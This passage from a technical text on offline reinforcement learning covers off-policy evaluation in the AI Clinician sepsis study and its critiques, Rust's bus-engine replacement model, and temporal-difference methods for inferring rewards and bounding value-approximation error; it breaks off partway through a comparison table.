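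Removing any one of the three ingredients prevents the failure in this example. For instance, we could use a table with a separate entry for each state, or use the full sum of later rewards as the target. A target network does not prevent the failure, because the regression multiplies w by 1.9 between refreshes of the frozen target. Least-squares TD gives w = 0 immediately because it solves for w directly instead of updating it in steps, but its solution can still be inaccurate with off-policy data.

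### Actions the operator never took

Even a stable learner can give far too high a value to an action that is missing from the log. The regression has to estimate that value without data, and the maximum in Q-learning favours estimates that are too high. Suppose ten possible releases are all worth 50 and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten estimates will average 53.1. If new errors of this size entered at every step, bootstrapping would accumulate them until the estimates were about 58 too high, which is more than the true value. A learner that could operate the dam would try the overrated release and correct its estimate from the result, but an offline learner can't do this because it has only the log.

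*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports the same problem with hospital records of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm favoured minimal treatment, for which it had hardly any data.

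Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a penalty to the regression for each logged decision:

c [ln Σ exp(Q(s,b)) − Q(s,a)]

Here a is the operator's action, the sum runs over all actions b, and c sets the strength of the penalty. If the operator's action scores 46 and an untried one scores 54, the bracket is about 8, and the learner can reduce it by lowering the untried action's value. The bracket is also the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the operator's choice with σ = 1. The penalty is therefore smaller when the learner's values predict the operator's choices better, whatever those choices earned. This makes the learner safer, but its values no longer estimate recorded reward alone, because they also reflect which actions operators usually chose.

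Implicit Q-learning, from Kostrikov, Nair and Levine in 2021, avoids evaluating untried actions. It estimates V(s) from the Q-values of logged actions only, and weights errors unequally so that V(s) lies near the value of the better actions. Suppose the manager of a high reservoir releases water in 80 per cent of weeks, with a Q-value of 52, and holds it in the rest, with a Q-value of 54. A plain average gives 52.4. If squared errors for Q-values above the estimate count nine times as much as those for Q-values below it, the estimate is 53.4. Increasing the ratio moves the estimate towards 54, the value of the best action that the manager took. The ratio therefore determines whether the method values the operator's policy, the best policy that the log can support, or something in between.

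Recent tests of the conservative approach give mixed results. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained several offline learners on fixed data from simulated patients, then ran their policies in the simulator. With conservative Q-learning, policies tailored to individual patients led to less organ failure than a single policy for everyone, but policies tailored to groups of similar patients did worse than the single policy. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) combines learned values with a language model. It also addresses the problem that maximising value tends to favour treatments that cannot be verified from the records.

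### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to use operators' own log to improve on their decisions concerns sepsis. Doctors treat falling blood pressure in sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but disagree about how much of each to give. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to look for better doses.

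They developed the system on 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other American hospitals. For each patient they took up to 72 hours of data around the onset of sepsis, divided it into four-hour steps, and recorded 48 variables such as vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted these measurements into 750 states. Five dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors gave 25 actions. The only reward came at the end and was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The test hospitals had not recorded 90-day survival, so the researchers used survival to discharge instead. The discount factor was 0.99.

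They estimated the value of the clinicians' policy with the SARSA update, replaying 500,000 patient histories drawn from the training data. They found the optimised policy by counting transitions to build a model and solving it with policy iteration. They excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times to guard against untried actions. They repeated the process 500 times with different clusterings and kept the policy with the best lower confidence bound on held-out Boston patients.

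At the test hospitals, the clinicians' policy had an estimated median value of 56.9 and the optimised policy 84.5. The optimised policy would have given less fluid and had patients on vasopressors 30 per cent of the time instead of 17. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

### Valuing a policy that nobody followed

No patient received treatment from the AI Clinician, so the figure of 84.5 comes from off-policy evaluation, which estimates the value of one policy from a log of another. The researchers used importance sampling. It gives each patient's outcome a weight, the product over all steps of

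π_new(a|s) / π_log(a|s)

where π_log is the clinicians' policy and π_new is the policy under evaluation. Patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy count heavily, and the others count for little. Komorowski and colleagues used a weighted version, which divides by the average weight and so accepts some bias in return for less variance. They also softened the new policy to follow its recommendation 99 per cent of the time, because a strict policy would give zero weight to any patient with a single mismatch.

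The weights are very uneven. If clinicians choose the recommended treatment 30 per cent of the time, a patient whose treatment matches the recommendation for 13 steps in a row has a weight of about 5.5 million. If one of those steps instead uses a different treatment that clinicians also choose 30 per cent of the time, the weight is about 2,400 times smaller. A few matching patients can therefore determine the result.

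Gottesman, Komorowski and colleagues measured the problem on a very similar set-up a few months before the AI Clinician paper appeared. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients received treatment that fully matched the learned policy. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy of always giving the clinicians' most common treatment matched only 167 patients. One estimator ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors highest, because the patients who received neither were the least sick.

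They also give a formula for checking whether a value is plausible. If a fraction m of patients die and the average stay lasts T steps, the value is about γ^T × 100 × (1 − 2m). With the AI Clinician's discount factor γ and T = 13, the clinicians' value of 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 18 per cent, close to the 16.4 per cent who actually died in the test hospitals. The optimised policy's value of 84.5 corresponds to about 2 per cent. Different doses of fluids and vasopressors are unlikely to prevent nearly nine in ten deaths from sepsis, so much of the apparent gain probably comes from the evaluation method.

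The value of the clinicians' own policy is much easier to trust because it is close to an average of what happened to the patients. Gottesman and colleagues could estimate it with high confidence. But the clinicians' shortfall is the difference between the two values, so it is only as reliable as the worse estimate.

The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommended ones is weak evidence too. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between recommended and actual doses and got the same U-shaped curve, with the fewest deaths at zero gap. They got similar curves when the recommendation was random treatment or no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were small on the scale of the plot, so a large gap mainly identified very sick patients.

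This is confounding, which occurs when something affects both the treatment and the outcome and the analysis does not fully account for it. A doctor may see that a patient is deteriorating before any recorded variable shows it. The learner then compares patients who differed in ways the data did not capture, and attributes the difference in their outcomes to the treatment. The 750 states can worsen the confounding by grouping patients whose recorded histories differ. When Gottesman and colleagues reran a simpler clustering with 100 states from different random starting points, the resulting policies matched the first policy on only 26 per cent of treatments.

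Jeter and colleagues raised several of these points in a 2019 critique, including the high score of the no-drug policy. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that a bias towards healthy patients would have led their system to recommend no drugs, whereas it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. This rules out the crudest form of the bias but not subtler ones, since the patients whose treatment matches any given policy may be unusual. They also reported that 2.5 million simulated patient histories under the clinicians' policy gave a mortality of 22.47 per cent, against 22.5 per cent in the data. The fit is good, but it was tested on the policy that the log covers best. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of the logged decisions matched the system's recommendation;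 the other 237 states had less support. They stressed that the system was a proof of concept, nowhere near ready for use on patients.

### What later studies found

Several later studies examined choices that became standard after the AI Clinician, including its four-hour time steps. Komorowski and colleagues had themselves called these steps coarse, and *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) found that steps of one or two hours did better overall.

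Fixed time steps of any length may cause problems. A four-hour average can pair a drug with a blood pressure reading taken after it, which creates a sequence of events that no patient went through. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) tested the effect in a grid navigation task and a diabetes simulator, where the researchers could run the learned policies. Policies trained on evenly spaced data performed substantially worse when run. The journal version, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, adds that standard retrospective evaluation cannot detect this drop in performance if the evaluation data have the same spacing.

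The recorded actions and rewards can also mislead. Hospital staff sometimes enter a treatment late or wrongly, and *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) shows that off-policy evaluation can then estimate the value of the wrong policy. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) studies clot-preventing treatment in a registry of 129,000 stroke patients, using rewards based on a clinical outcome that depends on how ill the patient was at the start. With such rewards, a policy can seem to improve care when it has only picked up differences in prognosis. The guarantee that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged does not apply here, because the distortion is not potential-based.

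According to *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026), a policy can score well on fitted Q-evaluation by copying things that clinicians did for reasons other than treatment. Komorowski and colleagues had anticipated one such pattern and excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn care, since a learner might otherwise mistake stopping vasopressors for a treatment decision. The 2026 study audited learned policies by changing a patient's data and checking whether the recommendation changed sensibly. According to an abstract from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026), one policy reduced vasopressors as lactate rose, although rising lactate is a sign of worsening shock. A policy trained with conservative Q-learning did not do this.

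Only a trial can show whether a learned policy helps patients. The closest evidence concerns vasopressin, a drug that doctors add when the first vasopressor is not enough. In the OVISS study, Kalimouttou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to derive a rule for when to start it. According to a summary by the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM, 2025), doctors gave vasopressin to 31 per cent of 10,217 patients, while the rule would have given it to 87 per cent, generally earlier and at a less severe stage of illness. Patients whose care matched the rule had 19 per cent lower odds of dying in hospital.

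*Septischer Schock* (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, November 2026) reported on a randomised trial, published in JAMA, in which starting vasopressin earlier reduced neither mortality nor any other bad outcome. As reported, the trial compared earlier with later starts and did not test the OVISS rule, so the rule might still help by choosing the right patients. But earlier treatment is a large part of what the rule recommends, and random assignment removes the confounding that could have produced the 19 per cent.

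## How can values be inferred when the log holds choices but no rewards?

Many logs record what an operator did but not what the operator hoped to gain or avoid. For example, a bus garage's diary shows when a mechanic replaced an engine, but leaves out what the company would have lost in passengers and goodwill if the old engine had failed on the road. Since the 1980s, economists have handled such logs by assuming the operator chose well according to some reward, and searching for the reward that best explains the choices. TD learning helps with this search because it can compute values from the log for any candidate reward.

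### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

The best-known study of this kind, *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), examined the decisions of Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the Madison Metropolitan Bus Company in Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher could replace a bus's engine with a rebuilt one, which might waste a working engine, or keep the old one and risk a breakdown in service.

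Zurcher supplied monthly odometer readings and a repair diary for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985. He replaced engines after an average of about five years and 200,000 miles, but the mileage ranged from under 85,000 to over 387,000. Rust estimated the model on 104 of the newer buses, for which Zurcher could also give the replacement cost.

The state s is the mileage since the last replacement, and the two actions are keep and replace. The rewards are

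r(s, keep) = −c(s) and r(s, replace) = −RC − c(0)

where RC is the cost of a replacement and c(s) is the monthly cost of running an engine with mileage s. The running cost includes maintenance, fuel and insurance, plus whatever Zurcher thought a breakdown would cost in lost riders and goodwill. Rust had no data on breakdowns or running expenses, so he could infer only the total. Gumbel noise, as in the softmax rule, stands for what Zurcher saw and the log left out.

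The timing of Zurcher's engine replacements gives a clue to the buses' running costs. Replacing an engine cost about 9,500 dollars on the newest buses and 7,500 on a group from 1975. Yet Zurcher replaced the newest buses' engines 57,600 miles and 14.6 months earlier on average. If he was keeping costs down, the running costs of the newest buses must have risen faster with mileage than those of the 1975 group.

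When running cost is assumed to rise linearly with mileage, the estimated replacement cost is 11.7 times the noise scale σ for the newer buses and 10.1 times for the older ones. Dividing the actual replacement cost by these figures gives similar values of σ, about 810 dollars for the newer buses and 750 for the older ones. The estimated slopes then imply that monthly running costs rise by about 3.90 dollars for every 5,000 miles on the newer buses and 1.70 dollars on the older ones. At 200,000 miles, Zurcher acted as if a newer bus cost 156 dollars a month more to run than one with a fresh engine. These figures are rough, since the standard error of the steeper slope is more than a third of the slope.

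They also depend on Zurcher having looked ahead. Rust set the monthly discount factor at 0.9999 and tested it against zero, the value for a superintendent who ignored the future. He rejected zero with a p-value of 0.053, but a later reprocessing of the raw data raised that to 0.078, so the evidence of foresight is modest. Rust also assumed foresight because Zurcher had more than 20 years of experience and a job to keep. He acknowledged that the company moved older buses to lighter duties, which the model leaves out. That option reduces the need to replace engines, so the model may understate the cost of running a worn engine on a busy route.

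### Solving the problem for every guess

To find the costs, Rust needed the choice probabilities that any given costs would imply. These come from a version of the Bellman equation that allows for the noise:

V(s) = σ ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ), where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s')

The logarithm of the sum replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation, giving what economists and machine-learning researchers call the soft Bellman equation. The logarithm is larger than the highest Q because the operator expects to learn something useful before each choice.

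Rust's nested fixed point algorithm has two loops. The outer loop sets trial values for the unknown cost parameters θ. The inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for those values and uses the softmax rule to turn Q into choice probabilities. The algorithm then multiplies the probabilities of all Zurcher's recorded choices to get the likelihood of the log. The outer loop adjusts θ to raise this likelihood, and the process repeats until no small change in θ raises it further.

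The inner loop takes most of the computation. At a discount factor of 0.9999, value iteration needs about 23,000 sweeps to cut its error tenfold. Rust therefore started with value iteration and switched to policy iteration near the solution. This method is quick for a single mileage variable divided into 90 intervals, but far slower for a problem the size of the Waitaki reservoir model. The inner loop also has to start again from scratch for every trial value of θ.

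### Using the choice frequencies instead

Hotz and Miller (1993) avoided the inner loop in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*. If the operator's future choices follow the same policy as the past ones, a researcher can estimate that policy, π(a|s), from how often the operator chose each action in each state. The researcher can then compute the value of following it without finding the best policy. Hotz and Miller used the method to study parents' decisions about contraception.

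The action value then splits into the expected discounted sum of the rewards r and the gain the operator expects from unrecorded information. The choice frequencies determine the second part, because the noise term ε(a) averages −σ ln π(a|s) when the operator picks action a. For example, an operator who replaces an engine in only 20 per cent of months does so when unrecorded factors strongly favour replacement, so ε(replace) averages 1.61σ in those months. In the other 80 per cent, ε(keep) averages 0.22σ.

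Suppose engines are either new or old, and a new engine becomes old after one month at no cost. Each month with an old engine costs c. The superintendent can instead pay RC for a replacement and start the next month with a new engine. The log shows replacements in 20 per cent of the months that began with an old engine, γ is 0.9, and costs are in units of σ. Let H be the expected discounted number of months run on an old engine, counted from a month that begins with one. With probability 0.8 the superintendent keeps it, which adds 1 and leads to another such month. With probability 0.2 the next old engine is two months away. So

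H = 0.8 × (1 + 0.9H) + 0.2 × 0.81H, which gives H = 6.78

The same calculation works for the number of replacements and for the gain from unrecorded information:

| Expected discounted total | Keep now | Replace now | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months run on an old engine | 7.10 | 5.49 | 1.61 |
| Replacements | 1.53 | 2.37 | −0.85 |
| Later gains from unrecorded information | 3.82 | 3.44 | 0.38 |

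The log odds of keeping are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and the softmax rule says that they equal the difference in Q:

1.39 = −1.61c + 0.85RC + 0.38

If a replacement costs 5, then c is 2.01. Neither cost appears in the table, so the researcher can compute the table once and then try any pair of costs with simple arithmetic. This works whenever the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s,a) = θ·z(s,a), and only the weights θ are unknown.

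Hotz and Miller's estimator relies on observed choice frequencies, which can be far off because a log may contain only a few visits to each state. In *Swapping the Nested Fixed Point Algorithm*, Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002) address this by estimating θ, replacing the raw frequencies with the choice probabilities that θ implies, and estimating θ again, for as many rounds as desired. One round gives Hotz and Miller's estimator, and the limit of many rounds gives Rust's. All the estimators in between have the same distribution in very large samples. In small samples, further rounds improve precision but take more computation.

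The procedure still requires transition probabilities when it is repeated. The calculation of H used the fact that a new engine becomes old after exactly one month. With many continuous variables, such as storage, snowpack and fuel prices, a researcher has to model how they all move together, then either integrate over that model or divide the variables into a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables.

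### Temporal-difference learning without rewards

Each row of the engine table is a value function. The first row is the value of a superintendent's policy when the reward is 1 for each month on an old engine. TD learning can therefore estimate this value from the log. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) build their method on this idea in *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*.

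They set σ to 1 and define two functions of the state and action. The function h has one component for each feature in z and gives the expected discounted total of that feature. The function g does the same for the unrecorded information. Leaving out a constant that has no effect on choices, they satisfy

h(s,a) = z(s,a) + γ E[h(s',a')]

g(s,a) = γ E[g(s',a') − ln π(a'|s')]

where E averages over the next state s' and the operator's next action a'. Both have the form of the equation that SARSA solves, with z or −ln π as the reward. The log contains no rewards, but z is a known function of the recorded state and action, and a regression of actions on states can estimate π.

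The first version of the method uses least-squares TD, with z as the reward. The researcher chooses a list of basis functions φ(s,a), such as powers and products of mileage and age, and approximates each component of h by a weighted sum ω·φ(s,a). The weights are

ω = [Σ φ(s,a) (φ(s,a) − γφ(s',a'))ᵀ]⁻¹ Σ φ(s,a) z(s,a)

Replacing z with −γ ln π(a'|s') in the same formula gives the weights for g. If every state-action pair has its own basis function, the estimate of h equals the frequency method's estimate.

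The deadly triad does not cause runaway estimates here, because the policy being evaluated is the one that produced the log. But poorly chosen basis functions can still make the estimates inaccurate. Adusumilli and Eckardt prove that the error in h is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the error of the best approximation the basis functions allow. This multiplier is 20 at a discount factor of 0.95 and 10,000 at Zurcher's 0.9999. These are upper limits, and an error that raises every value equally does no harm, but they are a reason to choose the basis functions carefully when decisions are frequent. Adusumilli and Eckardt suggest choosing the number of basis functions by checking the TD errors on held-out data.

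Their second version, approximate value iteration, applies fitted Q-evaluation in the same way, using a machine-learning method such as a random forest or a neural network for the regression. Because z is known exactly, they advise predicting only h(s',a') in each round, then discounting the prediction and adding z. They suggest 20 rounds as a default. With γ at 0.95, up to 38 per cent of the error in the starting guess can remain after that many rounds, so it helps to start from the least-squares solution, which is quick to compute.

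The last step is to choose θ to maximise the likelihood of the recorded choices,

Σ ln { exp[h(s,a)·θ + g(s,a)] / Σ exp[h(s,b)·θ + g(s,b)] }

where the outer sum runs over the log and the inner one over all actions b. This is an ordinary logit regression, with the components of h as explanatory variables and g as a known addition to each score. It has no false peaks where a search could get stuck. If one of the features is revenue in dollars, its weight is 1/σ, and dividing the other weights by it turns them into dollars.

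None of these steps uses a transition model. The equations for h and g contain expectations over the next state, and a regression across the log can estimate them because each recorded next state is a draw from the true transition probabilities. Working without a transition model also helps when several operators affect each other, because the recorded next states already reflect what the others did. Predicting behaviour after a rule change may still require a transition model, though often of different dynamics from those in the log.

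When a researcher has the right transition model with a few parameters, Rust's algorithm makes better use of the data. Adusumilli and Eckardt point out that this advantage shrinks and eventually reverses as the model gets richer. The logit requires h for the actions that the operator did not take in each state, so the proofs assume that every action has at least some minimum probability in every state. If a dam manager never releases water in a drought, the estimate of h for releasing water in a drought is an extrapolation.

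### Repairing errors from the first step

The final regression treats h and g as exact, although they are estimates. Errors in the estimated choice probabilities have little effect on g. It depends on the average of ln π̂(a'|s') over the operator's actual choices, which is highest when π̂ is correct and changes little near that maximum. If the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and the estimates are 0.75 and 0.25, the average changes only from −0.500 to −0.507.

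This protection does not cover errors in h and g themselves. The sampling error of a regression weight normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of independent histories. When states are continuous, machine-learning estimates of h and g converge more slowly. Their errors pass into θ, so θ also converges more slowly and the usual confidence intervals are wrong.

The locally robust correction removes this effect. Write Q(s,a) for h(s,a)·θ + g(s,a). If h and g are right, the TD error

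z(s,a)·θ + γ[Q(s',a') − ln π(a'|s')] − Q(s,a)

averages zero after every state and action. An average that differs from zero shows where the estimates are off. The correction multiplies each TD error by a weight λ(s,a) and adds the result to the equation that determines θ. The weight measures how much an error in Q(s,a) would disturb the estimate of θ. An error in the value of a high-mileage engine also distorts the values of all the lower mileages that lead to it, so λ accumulates backwards through the log. A second TD calculation, with the previous state and action in place of the next, estimates it.

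After the correction, the remaining error depends on products and squares of the first-step errors. If each first-step error shrinks faster than n to the power −1/4, the remaining error shrinks faster than 1/√n. With 10,000 histories, for example, two first-step errors of 0.1 leave an error of about 0.01. Adusumilli and Eckardt also split the data in two and use the first-step estimates from one half to estimate θ in the other, so that overfitting in the first step can't bias the result.

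The correction does not help if the features leave out something the operator cared about, or if the noise is not Gumbel. The theory also assumes many separate histories of limited length. A fleet of 104 buses fits this fairly well, but a reservoir has only one long history, so confidence intervals for its manager's values rest on treating successive years as roughly independent. If a log combines choices by several operators with different preferences, an extension sorts the operators into a fixed number of types while estimating each type's weights.

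### Temporal-difference updates on simulated histories

Simulation is another way to compute the operator's values. In a 1994 method, Hotz and colleagues estimate the transition and choice probabilities from the log and use them to simulate many future paths from each state and action. They add up the discounted rewards along each path, including the −ln π terms, and average over the paths. Each path must be long enough that the discounted rewards after its end are negligible. With γ = 0.95 and a steady reward, a path needs about 90 steps to leave out less than 1 per cent of the discounted total.

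In *Reinforcement Learning Based Computationally Efficient Conditional Choice Simulation Estimation*, Khwaja and Srivastava (2026) observe that this procedure wastes most of what it simulates, because it updates only the value of the state and action where a path starts, even though the path passes through many others. They try two remedies.

The simpler remedy treats every point on the path as the start of a shorter path and updates its value too. Points near the end then get totals that are far too small, because the simulation stops soon after. The better remedy makes a SARSA update after each simulated step, with −γ ln π(a'|s') added to the reward. It uses the stored estimate for the next state and action in place of the rest of the path, so paths can be short. A variant simulates several steps before using the stored estimate. To find θ, Khwaja and Srivastava compute these values for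 each guess of θ and look for the guess whose implied choice probabilities are closest to the observed ones.

Unlike Adusumilli and Eckardt's method, theirs needs estimated transition probabilities. But it keeps a separate value for every state and action, so it avoids the approximation error that 1/(1 − γ) can magnify. This suits problems with a large but finite number of states. In their simulations, it was still faster than the older method with 5.77 million states.

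### Relatives from machine learning

The econometric methods above need someone to write down the features z. Machine-learning researchers have developed methods that learn the reward with neural networks instead.

Inverse soft Q-learning (IQ-Learn), which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, searches over Q directly. Any Q implies a soft value V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s,a), and the soft Bellman equation gives exactly one reward, r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')]. IQ-Learn searches for a Q that gives the operator's recorded actions high implied rewards and the starting states low values. It also penalises large implied rewards, usually by their squares.

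IQ-Learn's penalty selects small rewards from among those that fit the operator's choices. Without it, on a log of the operator's own behaviour, the V(s') terms cancel and the objective reduces to the average of Q(s,a) − V(s), which is the log-likelihood of the choices. Maximising that is ordinary imitation and leaves the reward undetermined. Selecting small rewards can be harmless for copying an operator, but there is no reason to think that a dam manager's true reward is the smallest one that fits. Rawat and Rust also report a criticism by Kang and colleagues that the method leaves Q undetermined for states and actions outside the operator's usual behaviour.

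Inverse temporal-difference learning, from Filos and colleagues in 2021, is closer to the method of Adusumilli and Eckardt. It uses successor features, which are expected discounted totals of features under a policy, so they are the same thing as h. Filos and colleagues learn the features as well. They train a network for the features z, another for the totals h, and a set of preference weights θ for each demonstrator. One part of the training makes h·θ predict the demonstrator's choices through the softmax rule. The other makes h satisfy its TD equation, which, given h, amounts to solving for the features:

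z(s,a) = h(s,a) − γh(s',a')

This method infers rewards from values, the reverse of ordinary TD learning. It assumes that the demonstrators share one set of features and differ only in the weights they give them. The method was designed to help a new agent learn its own task faster, so the features need not correspond to anything a manager would recognise.

The method also has no counterpart to g. In the engine example, dropping the 0.38 for unrecorded information lowers the estimated monthly cost of an old engine from 2.01 to 1.77. The lower estimate is correct if the superintendent's irregular choices were slips that brought no benefit, but too low if they reflected real information about the engines.

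The empirical risk method of Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) corrects for randomness in the next state, which affects rivers more than machines. Suppose holding water leads with equal chance to a state worth 50 or one worth 40. Even with a perfect Q, the squared TD error averages 0.95² × 25 = 22.6, because the next value varies. A network that minimises squared TD errors can lower this figure by moving its estimates of the two values closer together, which distorts them. As Rawat and Rust explain, Kang and colleagues train a second network to predict the average next value, use it to estimate the variance, and subtract that variance from the squared error. The remainder measures how far Q is from satisfying the Bellman equation.

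The method combines this measure with the likelihood of the choices and recovers the reward as Q(s,a) minus γ times the predicted average next value. It doesn't require a transition model or separately estimated choice probabilities, but it assumes that the reward of one anchor action is known in every state and that the networks are flexible enough to represent the true Q.

### Confidence intervals for a flexible reward

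A flexible reward fits the log better than a weighted sum of a few features, but it usually comes without a measure of uncertainty. Van der Laan and colleagues provide one for summaries of the reward, such as how well a different operating rule would do by the operator's own preferences. They start with the reward ln π(a|s), the logarithm of how often the operator takes action a in state s, which compares policies correctly under the existing dynamics. Because this reward can be estimated from the recorded choices, they can adapt existing methods of off-policy evaluation.

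The estimator first computes the quantity of interest from machine-learning estimates of the choice and transition probabilities, then adds two corrections. The first correction weights every action by its influence on the final answer and compares each recorded action with the average that the estimated policy predicts in that state. These differences average zero if the estimated policy is right; otherwise, their average measures the resulting bias. The second correction does the same for transitions. If the first step uses separate data and its estimates converge fast enough, the result is approximately normally distributed, which gives the confidence interval.

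The same approach covers the value an operator would achieve if one action were no longer available. It also covers quantities such as Zurcher's replacement cost, which becomes the coefficient in the best straight-line approximation to a flexible reward. This requires the average reward in each state under some reference policy. A second data set with recorded rewards could supply that average.

The interval covers only sampling error. It is computed assuming that the operator follows the softmax rule, that the discount factor is correct and that every action has a reasonable chance of occurring. If the operator is less patient than the researcher assumes, the interval could be narrow but around the wrong value.

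### From a learned reward to a value correction

None of these works estimates a value correction. We inferred the two procedures below from their methods. Both assume that a company knows the immediate rewards r and the model value V_M, and has a log of its operator's states and actions.

The first procedure leaves the correction free to take any shape that a list of state features x(s) allows, such as the storage level in each season. Set Δ(s) = δ·x(s), where δ is a list of unknown weights. Let x̄(s,a) be the average of x in the next state, according to the model's transition probabilities. Under the definition of Δ, the choice probabilities are then proportional to

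exp{ [Q_M(s,a) + γδ·x̄(s,a)] / σ }

The company can compute Q_M and x̄ from its model, so this is another logit regression, with 1/σ and δ/σ as the coefficients. It needs no TD calculation, because V_M already accounts for future rewards. For the half-full reservoir, it gives the same correction of 2.63 as estimating each state separately. Its advantage is that weeks with different storage levels all help to estimate the same few weights. The regression must exclude features that no action can influence, such as the date on its own.

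The second procedure explains the correction by an additional goal, and here TD learning is useful. The structural methods require the operator's values to be consistent with the operator's own later behaviour. If r were the whole reward and the model's transition probabilities were right, the soft Bellman equation would determine V completely, and no disagreement about goals could appear. So suppose that the operator also receives w·x(s) in each state, for example a bonus for every week in which the lake is high. The company runs TD(0) on the log with three different rewards: r, the features x, and the noise term −σ ln π. Call the resulting values R(s), X(s) and U(s). Adusumilli and Eckardt's likelihood, with r and x as the features, gives σ and w. The operator's value function is the sum of the three parts, so

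Δ(s) = [R(s) − V_M(s)] + w·X(s) + U(s)

The bracket compares the return of the operator's policy on the real river with the best policy's expected return under the model. The second term is the additional goal, and the third is the expected gain from information outside the log. Suppose starting next week with a high lake instead of a low one adds 1.5 high-lake weeks, after discounting. If the other two terms are the same at both levels, a correction of 2.63 corresponds to a bonus of 2.63/1.5 = 1.75 per high-lake week.

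This formula matches the definition of Δ only if the river behaves as the model predicts, because the definition uses the model's transition probabilities, while the log reflects the real ones. The first procedure requires neither this condition nor a theory of what the operator wants. If the two methods give clearly different corrections for the same log, the company has probably chosen the wrong additional goal, or its operator expects the river to behave differently from the model's predictions.

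## How close do learned values come to dynamic programming solutions?

Studies compare temporal-difference (TD) learning with dynamic programming in different ways. Some compare the learned values with the true value function. Others run the system with the learned policy and compare the reward it collects (its return) with that of the best policy. Econometric studies compare estimated reward parameters, such as the cost of a new engine, with the ones that generated the data. A method can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a dam model that overvalues every reservoir level by 1,000 has very inaccurate values but still leads to the right releases.

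### The same log gives the same answer

With a separate table entry for each state, TD learning and dynamic programming reach the same values if they work from the same log. TD(0) settles when the updates at each state add up to zero over the log, which happens when

V(s) = r̄(s) + γ Σ p̂(s'|s) V(s')

Here r̄(s) is the average recorded reward in state s, and p̂(s'|s) is the share of visits to s that led to s'. Policy iteration evaluates a policy by solving the same equation with the true probabilities. The equivalence also holds for logs without rewards, where Adusumilli and Eckardt's TD estimate with a full table is identical to the standard one.

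Both methods therefore reproduce the log's sampling errors. Suppose holding water in a half-full reservoir leads to a high reservoir with probability 0.8, but the log shows this in only 7 weeks out of 10. If a high reservoir is worth 50 and a low one 40, the average next value is 48, but both methods will use 47. If every state had an error of 1 in the same direction, the errors would accumulate to 0.95/0.05 = 19. Dynamic programming can do better if it has more accurate transition probabilities, for instance from inflow records that go back further than the log.

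Q-learning and dynamic programming also agree fairly well when both can use a full model of the system. *Reinforcement Learning Methods for the Stochastic Optimal Control of an Industrial Power-to-Heat System* (2024) applied them to industrial heating with uncertain electricity prices and wind. They produced similar value functions, and Q-learning was faster.

### When states share weights

Few logs visit every state often enough to estimate a separate value for each one. A weighted sum of features can approximate the values instead. Adusumilli and Eckardt bound the error of this approach at 1/(1 − γ) times the error of the closest fit those features allow, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 100 times that error.

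Let e be the root-mean-square error of the closest fit and E that of the TD solution, with states weighted by how often they appear in the log. The closest fit is a regression on the true values, which equal the average of r + γV(s'). The TD solution is the same regression with its own estimate in place of V(s'). The two targets differ by γ times the TD solution's error in the next state, so the two fits differ by at most γE. Therefore E ≤ e + γE, which gives the bound E ≤ e/(1 − γ).

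The worst case is actually much milder. The part of the true values that a regression leaves unexplained is uncorrelated with every combination of the features, so the two errors combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

E² ≤ e² + γ²E², which gives E ≤ e/√(1 − γ²)

This limit is 3.2 times at a discount factor of 0.95 and 7.1 times at 0.99. Rust used 0.9999 to model Harold Zurcher's engine replacements, where the limit is 71 times, compared with 10,000 under the other bound. Both bounds assume that the log comes from the policy being evaluated and reflects its long-run behaviour.

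A small example shows how these errors affect a water value. A reservoir alternates weekly between low and high. A low week costs 7.5 in replacement power and a high week earns 12, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.95 the true values are 40 for low and 50 for high. The learner has one feature, equal to 1 when the reservoir is low and 2 when it is high, so its estimates must be w and 2w for some weight w.

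The table compares three ways of choosing w. The last minimises the Bellman error, the difference between V(s) and the average of r + γV(s').

| | V(low) | V(high) | Value of a stored unit | Root-mean-square error in V | Root-mean-square Bellman error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 40 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
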